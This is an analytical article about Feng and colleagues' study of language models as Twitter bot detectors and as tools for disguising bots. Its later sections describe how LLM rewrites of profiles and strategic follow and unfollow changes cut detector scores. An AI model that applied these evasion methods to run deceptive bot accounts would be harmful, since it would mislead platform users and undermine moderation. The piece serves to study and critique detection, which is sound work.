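# "What Does the Bot Say?": Shangbin Feng and colleagues on large language models and social media bots

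## Social bots, bot detectors and Feng's earlier work on them

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Shangbin Feng, Herun Wan and colleagues (2024) asked whether large language models (programs like ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and follow written instructions) can detect social media bots better than existing detectors, and whether people who run bots could use such models to hide them. On Twitter accounts from 2022 and earlier, their best detector beat the strongest older one by up to 9.1%, and disguising bots with language models cut the scores of existing detectors by up to 29.6%.

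A social bot is a social media account run wholly or largely by software, often posing as a person. Researchers have linked such accounts to misinformation, election interference and extremist campaigns, and detection work mostly targets these malicious bots. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, point to hybrid accounts, or cyborgs, which act automatically under some human supervision, and warn that any count of bots depends heavily on the definition used. Twitter told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014 that 5% to 8.5% of its users were bots. Varol and colleagues estimated the share at 9% to 15%, and considered even 15% conservative because the more sophisticated bots may have passed for human in their data.

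A bot detector is a program that labels an account as bot or human. It can use three kinds of information. Metadata are the profile figures and settings, such as follower count, account age and whether Twitter has verified the account. Text is what the user writes in posts and the profile description. The network is who follows whom.

### The arms race

Feng and colleagues tell the history of detection as an arms race, and it runs through metadata, text and network in that order.

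Early detectors used metadata. Researchers chose numerical profile features by hand and trained an ordinary classifier on them, often a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. Bot makers responded by manipulating these numbers. Newer bots have plenty of friends and followers, use stolen profile pictures and post less. When Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) compared tweet counts in *TwiBot-20*, they found that bots posted less than people, contrary to their expectations, and did so in bursts separated by long pauses.

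Researchers then turned to text. They converted words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, first with simple word embeddings and later with language models such as RoBERTa, and trained classifiers on these numbers. Bot makers diluted their malicious posts with harmless ones copied from real users.

The third generation of detectors uses graph neural networks, which treat each account as a point in a network and judge it partly by the accounts connected to it. This helps because some bots look genuine individually and can be detected only as a group, such as the accounts that tried to sway the 2014 mayoral election in Rome. Advanced bots have responded by following and unfollowing accounts strategically, so that their connections no longer resemble those in the detector's training data.

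There is evidence that bot detectors become less accurate over time. Botometer, a public detection service, was 96% accurate on a collection of accounts from 2017 and 56% accurate on one from 2020. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to bots evolving. Some of it is probably due to the collections themselves, since the 2017 one contains a few well-defined types of bot and the 2020 one was meant to be varied. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much each explanation accounts for.

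### Reading the scores

Suppose a detector examines 100 accounts, 20 of them bots. It flags 10 accounts, and 8 of those really are bots. Accuracy is the share of all accounts it labels correctly: 8 bots caught plus 78 humans left alone, so 86%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of bots it flagged, 8 out of 20, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

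$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53,$$

and it stays low if either one is low.

A useless detector can have high accuracy. One that flagged nobody in this example would be right about 80 accounts in 100 but have an F1 of zero. NameBot, one of 35 published detectors that Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) re-ran in *TwiBot-22*, is a real example. It judges an account only by its username, and on their new collection it scored 70.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.005.

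Both headline figures of the 2024 study are relative changes in F1. The 9.1% gain is a rise from 0.726 to 0.792, or 6.6 percentage points, and the 29.6% loss is a fall from 0.766 to 0.539, or 22.7 points. The study gives both as "up to" figures because each is the largest of many results. Feng had helped build the older detector in both cases, BotPercent for the gain and BotRGCN for the loss.

### The two TwiBot collections

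Feng began this work at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, where the group's first problem was a lack of varied data. The largest labelled collection at the time held 50,538 accounts, all active around the 2018 US midterm elections, so it was of little use for studying bots outside politics.

Feng and colleagues collected the replacement, TwiBot-20, between July and September 2020. They started from 40 seed accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's, and worked outward along follow relations, up to three steps from each seed. The dataset has 229,573 users and 33.5 million tweets. Only 11,826 of the users are labelled, 6,589 as bots and 5,237 as humans, and the rest are included to fill in the network.

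The researchers hired five crowd workers to label each account and gave them a list of warning signs, such as identical repeated tweets and phishing links. They kept only the answers of workers who got more than 80% of a set of test questions right. If four of the five workers agreed, the researchers accepted the label. Otherwise, they sent the account a direct message with simple questions and judged the reply. They discussed the remaining accounts and discarded those they couldn't settle. Before these steps, they had already labelled every Twitter-verified account as human. This probably affects the detectors' scores, since detectors also use the verification status shown on the profile.

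TwiBot-22 has 88 million tweets and 1,000,000 users, 139,943 of them labelled as bots. The researchers started collecting data in January 2022 from a single account, the machine learning conference NeurIPS. At each step they added six of an account's neighbours, chosen to differ from one another or from the account on some profile figure such as follower count. By mid-March they had added likes, retweets, lists and hashtags, bringing the dataset to 14 kinds of relation.

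Nobody can label a million accounts by hand, so most of the labels come from other detectors:

1. Seventeen researchers from the group judged 1,000 accounts, five researchers to each.
2. The team trained seven classifiers on 800 of those accounts, ran them on everyone, and discarded the 40% of each classifier's verdicts that were least certain.
3. They added eight hand-written rules, for example on spam keywords.
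4. Snorkel, a system for reconciling noisy labels, combined all these votes, and a small neural network trained on the result gave every account its final label.

The final labels matched the experts' labels on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower.

Researchers still use TwiBot-22. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) describes its labels as 10.5% more accurate than those of TwiBot-20. That figure is the difference in percentage points between 90.5% and 80%, but the 80% was the pass mark for TwiBot-20's crowd workers, not a measure of its labels' accuracy. A separate check gives better evidence. Six researchers judged 500 accounts from each collection and agreed more often with the TwiBot-22 labels.

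The evaluation on TwiBot-22 is also partly circular. Three of the seven classifiers that helped produce the labels were graph neural networks, and one was of the same type as the network inside BotRGCN. BotRGCN had the highest accuracy of the 35 detectors, at 79.7%, and its lead may come partly from its resemblance to that classifier.

### The detectors

To get around the shortage of labelled accounts, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) first trained their detector, *SATAR*, on follower counts, which every account has. The network learned to predict whether an account was in the top 20% by followers from its tweets, other metadata and neighbours. They then tuned it to recognise bots. They chose follower count partly because it is expensive to fake on a large scale, at 13 to 19 dollars per 1,000 followers. SATAR reached an F1 of 0.864 on TwiBot-20.

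BotRGCN followed the same year and matters more for the 2024 study. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, turn each account into a list of numbers that covers its description, tweets and metadata. The network then updates every account's list using those of its neighbours:

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \Theta_{\text{self}}\, x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\, \Theta_r\, x_j^{(l)}$$

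Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the list for account $i$ after $l$ rounds, $r$ runs over the two relations "following" and "follower", $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours under that relation, and the $\Theta$s are weights learned in training. The new list is the sum of a reweighted copy of the old one, an average over the accounts that $i$ follows, and an average over its followers. The detector does this twice, so the list also includes information from neighbours' neighbours, and then classifies the account. An account with innocent tweets can therefore still look suspicious because of the accounts it follows or its followers. Changing these connections can change the classification, and the 2024 disguises were meant to exploit this weakness.

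In the paper that introduced BotRGCN, Feng and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.871 on TwiBot-20. (The 2024 study reports 0.766 for the same detector and dataset, before any bots are disguised.) When they removed one group of features at a time, the yes-or-no metadata mattered most. That metadata includes whether an account is verified, which fits the suspicion about TwiBot-20's labelling rule.

Later in 2021, Feng, Tan and colleagues replaced the plain average with learned weights in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers*, reasoning that a major news outlet influences its followers more than an ordinary user does. That raised F1 to 0.882. These improvements are small, and the network contributes less than the emphasis on graphs might suggest. When Feng and colleagues removed the graph component from BotRGCN, its accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell only from 85.7%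 to 82.6%, so metadata and text accounted for most of its performance there. The graph mattered more on TwiBot-22, where removing it lowered F1 from 0.575 to 0.412.

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) built *BotPercent* to estimate what share of a whole community is bots. They trained two metadata classifiers, two text models and four graph networks on merged collections of 1.2 million accounts. They then calibrated each one, adjusting its stated confidence to match how often it is right, and combined the predictions with learned weights. Combining them helps because detectors err in different directions. In test communities where exactly half the accounts were bots, metadata and text detectors generally found too few bots and graph detectors too many. BotPercent estimated that bots accounted for roughly 8% to 14% of the interactions with Elon Musk's Twitter poll on reinstating Donald Trump.

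The 2024 study adapts this design to language models. It gives each kind of information to a separate model and combines the models' answers by vote, an arrangement called an ensemble.

### Two other lines of work

Giving a language model a follow list assumes that the model can understand a network described in words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, had tested this with NLGraph, a set of 29,370 network problems in plain English. Given a few solved examples, a GPT-3 model was right 84.7% of the time about whether two points were connected, compared with 50% for guessing. On harder problems, such as finding a path that visits every point, extra examples could make performance worse. Performance on the connection task also fell by more than 40% when the network was a simple chain or a set of tight clusters. Wang and colleagues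 suspected that the model was relying on cues like how often a point appeared in the problem instead of tracing the links.

The bot study cites this work as grounds for trusting language models with follow relations. That support is fairly weak, and a 2024 follow-up weakened it further. The follow-up tested whether models trained on such puzzles generalise beyond the patterns in their training data, and Feng's one-line summary of the result begins "Mostly no". However, the bot task is easier in one respect, because the model sees a list of direct neighbours with some information about each and doesn't have to trace a path.

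The other line of work concerns political bias. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found that language models have political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their training text, and that these leanings carry over into hate speech and misinformation detectors built on the models. In the 2024 study, Feng and his co-authors say they expect the same of bot detection but leave testing this to future work.

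Feng is still a doctoral student at the University of Washington under Yulia Tsvetkov, who co-authored the bot study. According to the university's Allen School, Feng now works mainly on "model collaboration", in which models trained by different people on different data work together.

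## The experiment on language models as bot detectors

Feng and colleagues described each Twitter account in a few lines of plain English and asked a language model whether the account was a bot. They did this five times per account, with a different selection of facts each time, and took the majority answer.

### Five predictors and a vote

The five predictors differ in what their prompts contain:

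1. The metadata predictor gets the username and five profile figures: followers, accounts followed, tweets, years active and whether Twitter has verified the account.
2. The text predictor gets the profile description.
3. A combined predictor gets both.
4. The first follow-relation predictor gets both, plus the metadata and descriptions of up to five followers and up to five accounts that the target follows, in random order.
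5. The second follow-relation predictor gets the same kind of list with the most similar neighbours first. A smaller language model converts each account's text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

In the main part of the paper, Feng and colleagues say the text predictor judges each of a user's posts and then combines the judgments by vote. But the prompts in their appendix contain only the user's profile description, usually a sentence or two. The predictor's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model can spot bots by reading their tweets.

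Feng and colleagues used each predictor in two ways. For in-context learning, they left the model unchanged and put 16 labelled examples in the prompt. The metadata predictor got a random set, half bots and half humans, while the text predictor got the training texts most similar to the target account's. For instruction tuning, they trained the model further on 1,000 labelled accounts. Each training item had a short instruction, an input (some examples and a target account) and the correct label as the output.

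For example, an invented account might have 2,100 followers, follow 2,300 accounts and have posted 48,000 tweets in three years. It isn't verified, and its description is "Dad of two, coffee, honest market tips". The metadata predictor labels it a bot, perhaps because it averages 44 tweets a day. The combined predictor also labels it a bot. The random-order follow predictor does too, because several of the followers are bots. The text predictor and the similarity-order follow predictor label it human. The final label is "bot", by three votes to two.

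The five predictors share much of their input. Four see the metadata and four see the description, so one misleading number in the metadata can sway four votes at once.

The models were Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and LLaMA2-70B (70 billion), which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5, which the study calls ChatGPT. The test sets were 1,183 accounts from TwiBot-20 and 340 from TwiBot-22. Feng and colleagues don't give the share of bots in either set, but their scores imply about 54% and 50%. The 340 are among the accounts that human experts had labelled, so TwiBot-22's machine-made labels affect the training but not the test.

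### Results

Without tuning, the models did poorly. Averaged over both test sets, accuracy was 0.57 for Mistral-7B, 0.63 for LLaMA2-70B and 0.65 for GPT-3.5. A coin flip would get 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt helped, up to 16, the most that Feng and colleagues tried. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Feng said that judging an account is much more complex than recalling a fact or solving a school maths problem.

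Extra information often made the untuned models worse. On TwiBot-20, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.793 with metadata alone and 0.460 when the prompt also included the description and randomly ordered neighbours. The vote of all five predictors scored 0.557. Flagging every account in that test set as a bot would give an F1 of 0.70.

Tuning changed this. The table shows the tuned GPT-3.5 predictors next to the strongest older detector on each test set. The older detectors are BIC, which combines text and network data, and BotPercent.

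| Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIC | 0.876 | 0.891 | – | – |
| BotPercent | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted, vote of five | 0.632 | 0.557 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned, metadata | 0.812 | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.764 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned, description | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned, both | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.721 | 0.758 |
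| GPT-3.5, tuned, neighbours in random order | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.761 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned, neighbours by similarity | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned, vote of five | 0.899 | 0.915 | 0.769 | 0.792 |

Mistral-7B ended up much weaker. Tuning raised the F1 of its vote from 0.573 to 0.718 on TwiBot-20 and from 0.533 to 0.623 on TwiBot-22, where flagging everyone would score 0.67. Voting actually hurt this model. Its random-order follow predictor reached 0.750 and 0.721 alone. (Feng and colleagues also give the tuned vote an accuracy of 0.804 on TwiBot-20, but its precision and recall imply about 0.73.)

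Language models need far more computing than the older detectors. Feng and colleagues argue that this is worth it, because labels are hard to get and often wrong, while computing keeps getting cheaper. The older detectors were trained on about 8,000 labelled accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22, while the tuned language models used 1,000. The argument is reasonable, but Feng and colleagues did not train the older detectors on the same 1,000 accounts, which would have tested it. A simple classifier may perform almost as well with fewer examples.

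### How large the gains are

The 9.1% gain in F1 on TwiBot-22 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 0.731 to 0.769, or about 13 more correct classifications out of 340 accounts. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between them.

The ensemble's lead over BotPercent may be smaller than 13 accounts. The precision and recall in Feng and colleagues' results imply that the ensemble caught 156 of the 170 bots and wrongly flagged 68 of the 170 humans, which makes its accuracy 0.759 rather than the printed 0.769. BotPercent caught about 121 bots and wrongly flagged about 43 humans. The ensemble therefore caught some 35 more bots but wrongly flagged some 25 more humans, a net gain of about 10 accounts, and the two detectors disagreed on at least 60. If a coin flip had decided which detector was right each time they disagreed, a gap of 10 or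 more would still appear about a quarter of the time.

F1 makes the improvement look bigger because it doesn't count the humans whom the detector correctly identifies as human. When half the accounts are bots, a detector can raise its F1 by flagging more accounts as bots.

Two other oddities in the TwiBot-22 results are reasons for some caution. Botometer's accuracy is 0.755, higher than BotPercent's, but its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 189 humans, when there were only 170. Its scores probably come from a different sample. The tuned description predictor has exactly the same accuracy, F1, precision and recall as the similarity-order predictor, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

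The TwiBot-20 result is more reliable. Of 1,183 accounts, the ensemble classified about 27 more correctly than BIC did. The vote contributed little to this, since the ensemble beat the random-order follow predictor by only about 11 accounts. Without information about neighbouring accounts, tuned GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.865, the same as BotPercent and below BIC, so the record on TwiBot-20 depends on the follow-relation predictors.

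### The neighbours' labels

In Feng and colleagues' appendix, the prompts for those predictors list the target's followers and the accounts it follows "and their labels", which show whether each of these accounts is a bot. A platform looking for bots usually doesn't know this. It could use the results of an earlier round of detection, but those would contain errors.

This also makes the comparison with older detectors uneven. BotRGCN, for example, is trained on labelled accounts, but when it classifies an account it uses only the neighbours' descriptions, tweets and metadata.

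It's hard to say how much the labels helped. Only about 5% of the accounts in TwiBot-20 have one, and Feng and colleagues don't explain what the prompt contained for the rest. Every account in TwiBot-22 has a label, yet the follow-relation predictors did no better there than the metadata predictor, which is some evidence against a large effect. Rerunning the TwiBot-20 test without the labels would answer the question, but Feng and colleagues don't report doing this.

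### When bots are rarer

Both test sets are about half bots. On Twitter itself, bots were probably much rarer.

Suppose one account in ten is a bot, which fits the estimates from both *Online Human-Bot Interactions* and Tan and colleagues. On TwiBot-20, the tuned ensemble caught 97.6% of bots and, judging from its precision of 0.861, wrongly flagged about 18.6% of humans. If those two rates stay the same, the share of flagged accounts that are bots is

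$$\frac{0.976 \times 0.1}{0.976 \times 0.1 + 0.186 \times 0.9} \approx 0.37.$$

If 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots, the detector would flag 98 of them along with 167 of the 900 human accounts, so most of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

With the TwiBot-22 rates, the ensemble's precision would be about 20%, because it wrongly flagged 40% of the humans in that dataset. BotPercent wrongly flagged only 25%, so its precision would be 24%. Its accuracy would also be higher (0.74 against 0.63), and its F1 slightly higher. The ensemble's lead on TwiBot-22 thus depends on testing with as many bots as humans.

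A platform could reduce false alarms by flagging only the accounts that the model classifies as bots with the most confidence, though it would then miss more bots. The share of accounts that are bots is also disputed. The University of Washington's announcement cites an outside study that estimated it at between a third and two thirds in 2022. If a third of accounts were bots, the TwiBot-20 ensemble would have a precision of 72%.

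### Criticism of the benchmarks

All these scores also depend on the quality of the labelled collections. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested simple decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, on 11 collections of Twitter accounts. On TwiBot-20, asking only whether an account was verified gave an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. This is slightly better than the tuned GPT-3.5 metadata predictor, whose prompt includes verification along with the other profile figures.

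Hays and colleagues suggest two reasons. The collection grew outward from famous, verified accounts, which tend to follow each other, and the labelling rule marked every verified account as human. Other collections have similar quirks. In one, a rule based on whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was 98% accurate, because the human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters.

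Such rules mostly don't carry over from one collection to another, as they should if they captured a real difference between bots and people. When Hays and colleagues trained a larger classifier on nine of the other collections and tested it on TwiBot-20, its accuracy was 0.52. That classifier used only a few activity and follower counts, so a language model might transfer better, but the 2024 study didn't test its detectors across collections. Hays and colleagues didn't examine TwiBot-22.

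In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that this comparison is unfair because a rule fitted to one collection will naturally do well there against a general-purpose detector. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped build Botometer. The group also objects that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled examples and then criticised the whole field, which also has other methods, such as looking for groups of accounts that act in unison. They point out that the makers of the data had used verification to select and label accounts, which gives an unfair advantage to a detector that relies on verification.

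That last point is a fair defence of general-purpose detectors, but it counts against the 2024 study, which included verification in its prompts. One sample prompt in the appendix uses a verified account with 4.8 million followers as its example of a human. Tan and colleagues had already shown that relying on verification can make a detector fragile. When they marked every test account as verified, BotRGCN's F1 fell to 0.003, while BotPercent's was still 0.656. This matters in practice because Twitter now sells the check mark to subscribers. The language-model detectors didn't go through this test.

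Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, go much further and call the whole field "fundamentally flawed". They argue that studies that count every account above some Botometer score as a bot have mostly studied misclassified people. Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil judge a whole field by one detector, and that part of their evidence is a small set of public figures' accounts, which are often managed by social media teams. Cresci and colleagues seem right that the claim is too broad, but false positives remain a serious worry, as the one-in-ten example shows.

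Better labels would help, but people also find it hard to tell bots from humans. For a later dataset, described in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), researchers recruited 315 annotators and kept the 300 who scored above 80% on a set of check accounts. Their agreement was still only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With labels like these, small differences between the top-ranked detectors may mean very little.

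### Limits that the authors state

Feng and colleagues tested only Twitter accounts from 2022 and earlier, mostly English-speaking ones. They wanted newer data, but X (formerly Twitter) had ended its access programme for academic researchers. They expect the method to work on other platforms, such as TikTok and Reddit, but have not tried it there. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the focus on Twitter and the lack of data in languages other than English among the field's main problems. According to the University of Washington's announcement, language models used as detectors could also leak personal information.

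Feng and colleagues also suspect that their detectors treat some groups of users unfairly, because language models pick up stereotypes and chance associations from their training text. For example, the account to classify in their own prompts describes itself as a "Day 1 Trump supporter" and lists political hashtags. A model that learns to associate such slogans with bots will flag real people who use them. The labels could add to the problem, since Hays and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators are too quick to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

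For these reasons, Feng and colleagues recommend using the detectors only for a first screening and leaving moderation decisions to people. That would be a lot of work, since reviewers in the one-in-ten example would have to clear 167 people to find 98 bots.

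## The experiment on disguising bots, and how the authors handled misuse

In the other half of the study, Feng and colleagues had language models edit the records of known bots in TwiBot-20 to make the accounts look more human, as a bot maker might. They then ran detectors on the edited records and compared the scores with those for the originals.

The researchers altered accounts only within the dataset and never put a disguised one on Twitter. The results therefore show how detectors respond to altered data, but not whether a disguised account would avoid removal on a live platform, where other users can report it and the company can see much more than a dataset contains.

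### The disguises

LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5 edited the bot accounts. In some tests the model rewrote a bot's text to sound like a genuine user's, sometimes with examples to imitate or feedback from a classifier. In others it suggested accounts for the bot to follow or unfollow. The remaining tests combined the two. Nine strategies and two models produced 18 edited versions of the test set.

Feng and colleagues describe the text edits as rewritten posts, but in their appendix the models rewrite only profile descriptions. The models therefore probably didn't edit the tweets, which would limit the effect on a detector like BotRGCN that also uses tweets. The researchers left metadata unchanged because a language model has little control over an account's age or follower count.

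### What happened to the detectors

The headline loss of 29.6% comes from a single combination of language model, disguise method and detector. When LLaMA2-70B both added and removed accounts that the bots followed, BotRGCN's F1 fell from 0.766 to 0.539. Judging by the scores, BotRGCN caught about 80% of the bots before the change and about 44% after it. When GPT-3.5 made the same kind of change, F1 fell only to 0.685, a loss of 10.6%.

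The University of Washington's announcement says that the strategies, "particularly rewriting the bots' posts", cut the detectors' effectiveness by as much as 30%, but the results don't support the emphasis on rewriting. Rewriting alone never lowered any detector's F1 by more than 8%, and the largest drop was in one of the new language-model predictors.

Feng and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on average by 10.9% for BotPercent, 7.7% for BotRGCN and 2.3% for the ensemble of tuned GPT-3.5 predictors. The first two figures are relative losses, but the third matches the ensemble's loss in percentage points. The table gives both measures for all three detectors, and its last two columns separate the effects of the two basic kinds of edit.

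| Detector | Accuracy before | Relative loss, all edits | Points lost, all edits | Points lost, rewriting only | Points lost, follow changes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BotPercent | 0.755 | 10.9% | 8.2 | 7.9 | – |
| BotRGCN | 0.737 | 7.7% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 ensemble | 0.899 | 2.6% | 2.35 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The ensemble still comes out ahead on a common scale. But rewriting lowered the scores of BotRGCN and the ensemble by the same 1.7 points, so the ensemble's advantage over BotRGCN comes entirely from being less affected by changes to the follow list. This makes sense because BotRGCN always uses an account's connections, while three of the ensemble's five votes don't use the follow list.

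Unfollowing accounts was more effective than following new ones. Feng and colleagues report that removals lowered detection accuracy by an average of 5.0%, compared with 2.5% for additions. They suggest that it is easier to spot a connection that makes a bot look suspicious than to pick a good new one. Removals are also easy for a real operator, because an account can unfollow others without their cooperation.

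### The doubtful BotPercent figures

BotPercent starts this experiment with an accuracy of 0.755 and an F1 of 0.731. In the detection experiment, on the same 1,183 accounts, it had an accuracy of 0.845 and an F1 of 0.865. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower scores are identical to those of a RoBERTa-based text classifier in the earlier results.

There is further reason to distrust the starting score. Tan and colleagues designed BotPercent with four graph networks, but Feng and colleagues treat it as a detector that ignores the social network, so they report no result for it when a bot changes which accounts it follows. They may have used a reduced version of BotPercent or copied the wrong row.

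The other reason is arithmetical. Disguises change only the bots, so a detector that judges each account separately should label the humans exactly as before, and its accuracy and F1 should rise or fall together. But after one set of rewrites by LLaMA2-70B, BotPercent's accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.689 while its F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.737. That can't happen if the rewriting is the only difference between the two runs.

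If BotPercent really started at 0.845, its average loss was about 20%, nearly twice the reported 10.9%. The reported figure is therefore a poor measure of the detector's vulnerability, which could well be greater.

### Why the language-model detectors held up

Some disguises backfired and improved detection. After GPT-3.5 edited both the text and the follow lists, the accuracy of the similarity-order follow predictor rose from 0.884 to 0.905, or about 25 more correct labels. Several of GPT-3.5's rewrites also helped the predictor that uses metadata and the description catch bots.

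Feng and colleagues suggest that a language model may recognise traces of its own writing. The ensemble, built on GPT-3.5, lost an average of 3.0 points when LLaMA2-70B did the editing and 1.7 when GPT-3.5 did. Both older detectors lost slightly more to GPT-3.5's edits, which suggests that LLaMA2-70B wasn't simply better at disguising bots. This is decent evidence that models recognise their own writing, though it comes from only two models. The effect would also give a platform little protection, because bot makers can choose a different model from the one the platform uses.

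A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't design the disguises to fool the new detectors. The classifier that gave feedback was a small text model trained on profile descriptions, closely related to the text models in older detectors. Its bot scores fell steadily over successive rewrites, and they fell further for GPT-3.5 than for LLaMA2-70B. Yet the ensemble did better on GPT-3.5's guided rewrites (0.886) than on LLaMA2-70B's (0.850), so fooling the classifier didn't reliably translate into fooling the ensemble. A bot maker who could query the ensemble itself might evade it considerably better, so the 2.6% loss is not an upper limit.

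### Confidence scores

A detector can also report how confident it is, and moderators might use that number to decide which accounts to review first. To check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a detector is right, Feng and colleagues used a standard statistic, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

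Here $n_b$ is the number of accounts in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of accounts, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group that the detector labels correctly, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the detector's average stated confidence for that group.

Suppose a detector labels 100 accounts. It is 90% confident about 60 of them but right about only 42, or 70%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and right about 24, or 60%. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

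The tuned GPT-3.5 detectors had a calibration error of around 0.2 on the original accounts. Combined edits to text and follow lists raised it by 28.4% on average, to roughly 0.26. Feng and colleagues describe the original error as moderate calibration, which seems generous. An error of 0.2 means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. If the detectors were overconfident, only about 70% of the accounts they labelled as bots with 90% confidence might actually be bots.

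This weakens the idea of limiting false alarms by acting only on the most confident labels. A platform would first have to check on its own data how often labels given with 90% confidence are correct, and repeat the check as bots changed. Feng and colleagues report calibration only for their own detectors, so the study can't show whether calibration worsened more or less in the older ones.

### Did the rewrites keep their content?

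A disguise is useless to a bot maker if it removes the message the bot was meant to spread. To test whether the rewritten texts kept their content, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, to rate their similarity to the originals on a four-point scale. They concluded that the rewrites generally kept the content.

That check is fairly weak. The researchers don't report comparing GPT-4's ratings with human ones, and two texts can be similar in topic without being equally useful to a propagandist or a scammer. When the researchers read some of the rewrites themselves, they found changes that would matter to a bot's operator. The models sometimes invented personal details, including a job as a newspaper reporter, and sometimes changed the language of the original. A bot meant for Spanish speakers is much less useful if its profile is now in English.

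The rewrites also left traces, such as frequent added emojis and overuse of the word "regular", which people rarely use to describe themselves. Feng and colleagues expect future detectors to use such signals. The changes to follow lists were less obvious. The models didn't apply a simple rule such as following popular accounts, and the accounts they chose varied widely in follower count and other profile figures.

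Relying on traces in the text is risky. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), by Yichen Wang, Feng and colleagues, tested eight detectors of machine-written text against 12 attacks, including small edits, paraphrasing and changes to how the text was generated. Although the attackers had no access to the detectors, performance fell by 35% on average, and almost none of the detectors withstood every attack.

*Stumbling Blocks* measures performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. For three detectors that judge a text by how predictable its words are, AUC fell by 51% on average, enough to reduce even a perfect detector to guessing. It fell by 29% for DetectGPT, which compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. These percentages aren't comparable with the bot study's, which measure accuracy and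 F1 on whole accounts instead of single texts. But they suggest that a platform couldn't rely on a machine-text detector to catch rewritten profiles.

### From building detectors to building disguises

Feng's earlier bot papers aimed to improve defence by introducing new detectors, labelled datasets to test them on, and a way to estimate the share of bots in a community. The 2024 study had the same aim, but this time the researchers disguised bots to evade detection. Feng had been lead author of both BotRGCN, the detector whose performance fell most, and TwiBot-20, the dataset used in the test.

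Security researchers call this threat modelling, or working out what an attacker could do so that defenders can prepare. The people who built a detector are well placed to find its weak points, but their findings can also help people who want to run bots, a problem known as dual use.

In their ethics statement, Feng and colleagues argue that the work is essential for understanding the risks of language models and developing defences, but concede that it also makes misuse more likely. Their remedy is "controlled access" to the social media data and the trained models, for research purposes only.

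Yulia Tsvetkov, the senior author, took a similar position in the university's August 2024 announcement, calling the work "only a scientific prototype". Tsvetkov said, "We aren't releasing these systems as tools anyone can download", explaining that the team was also experimenting with how to create an evasive bot.

### What is public

A footnote on the paper's first page seems to contradict this. It says that code and data "will be publicly available" on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with no exception for the disguises.

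At least some of the study's code is public, and Feng's website links to it. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) report using the official repository to run the language-model detector with four open models. They needed only the detector, so their work doesn't show whether the repository also has the code for disguising bots.

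The statements are consistent if the authors published code but restricted access to the tuned models and the full account data. The public sample of TwiBot-20 used in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) fits this reading, since it contains just 100 accounts. But a person with programming skills hardly needs a finished tool, because "What Does the Bot Say?" describes the disguises closely enough to repeat them, and anyone can use the language models that did the editing.

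Another weakness of restricting access to the tuned models is that it mainly restricts the defence, because the models that Feng and colleagues tuned were the detectors. To disguise bots, they used LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5 as supplied by their makers, and the only extra model was a small classifier that gave feedback. The restriction still has some use, because a bot maker with a copy of a detector can practise against it until a disguise works.

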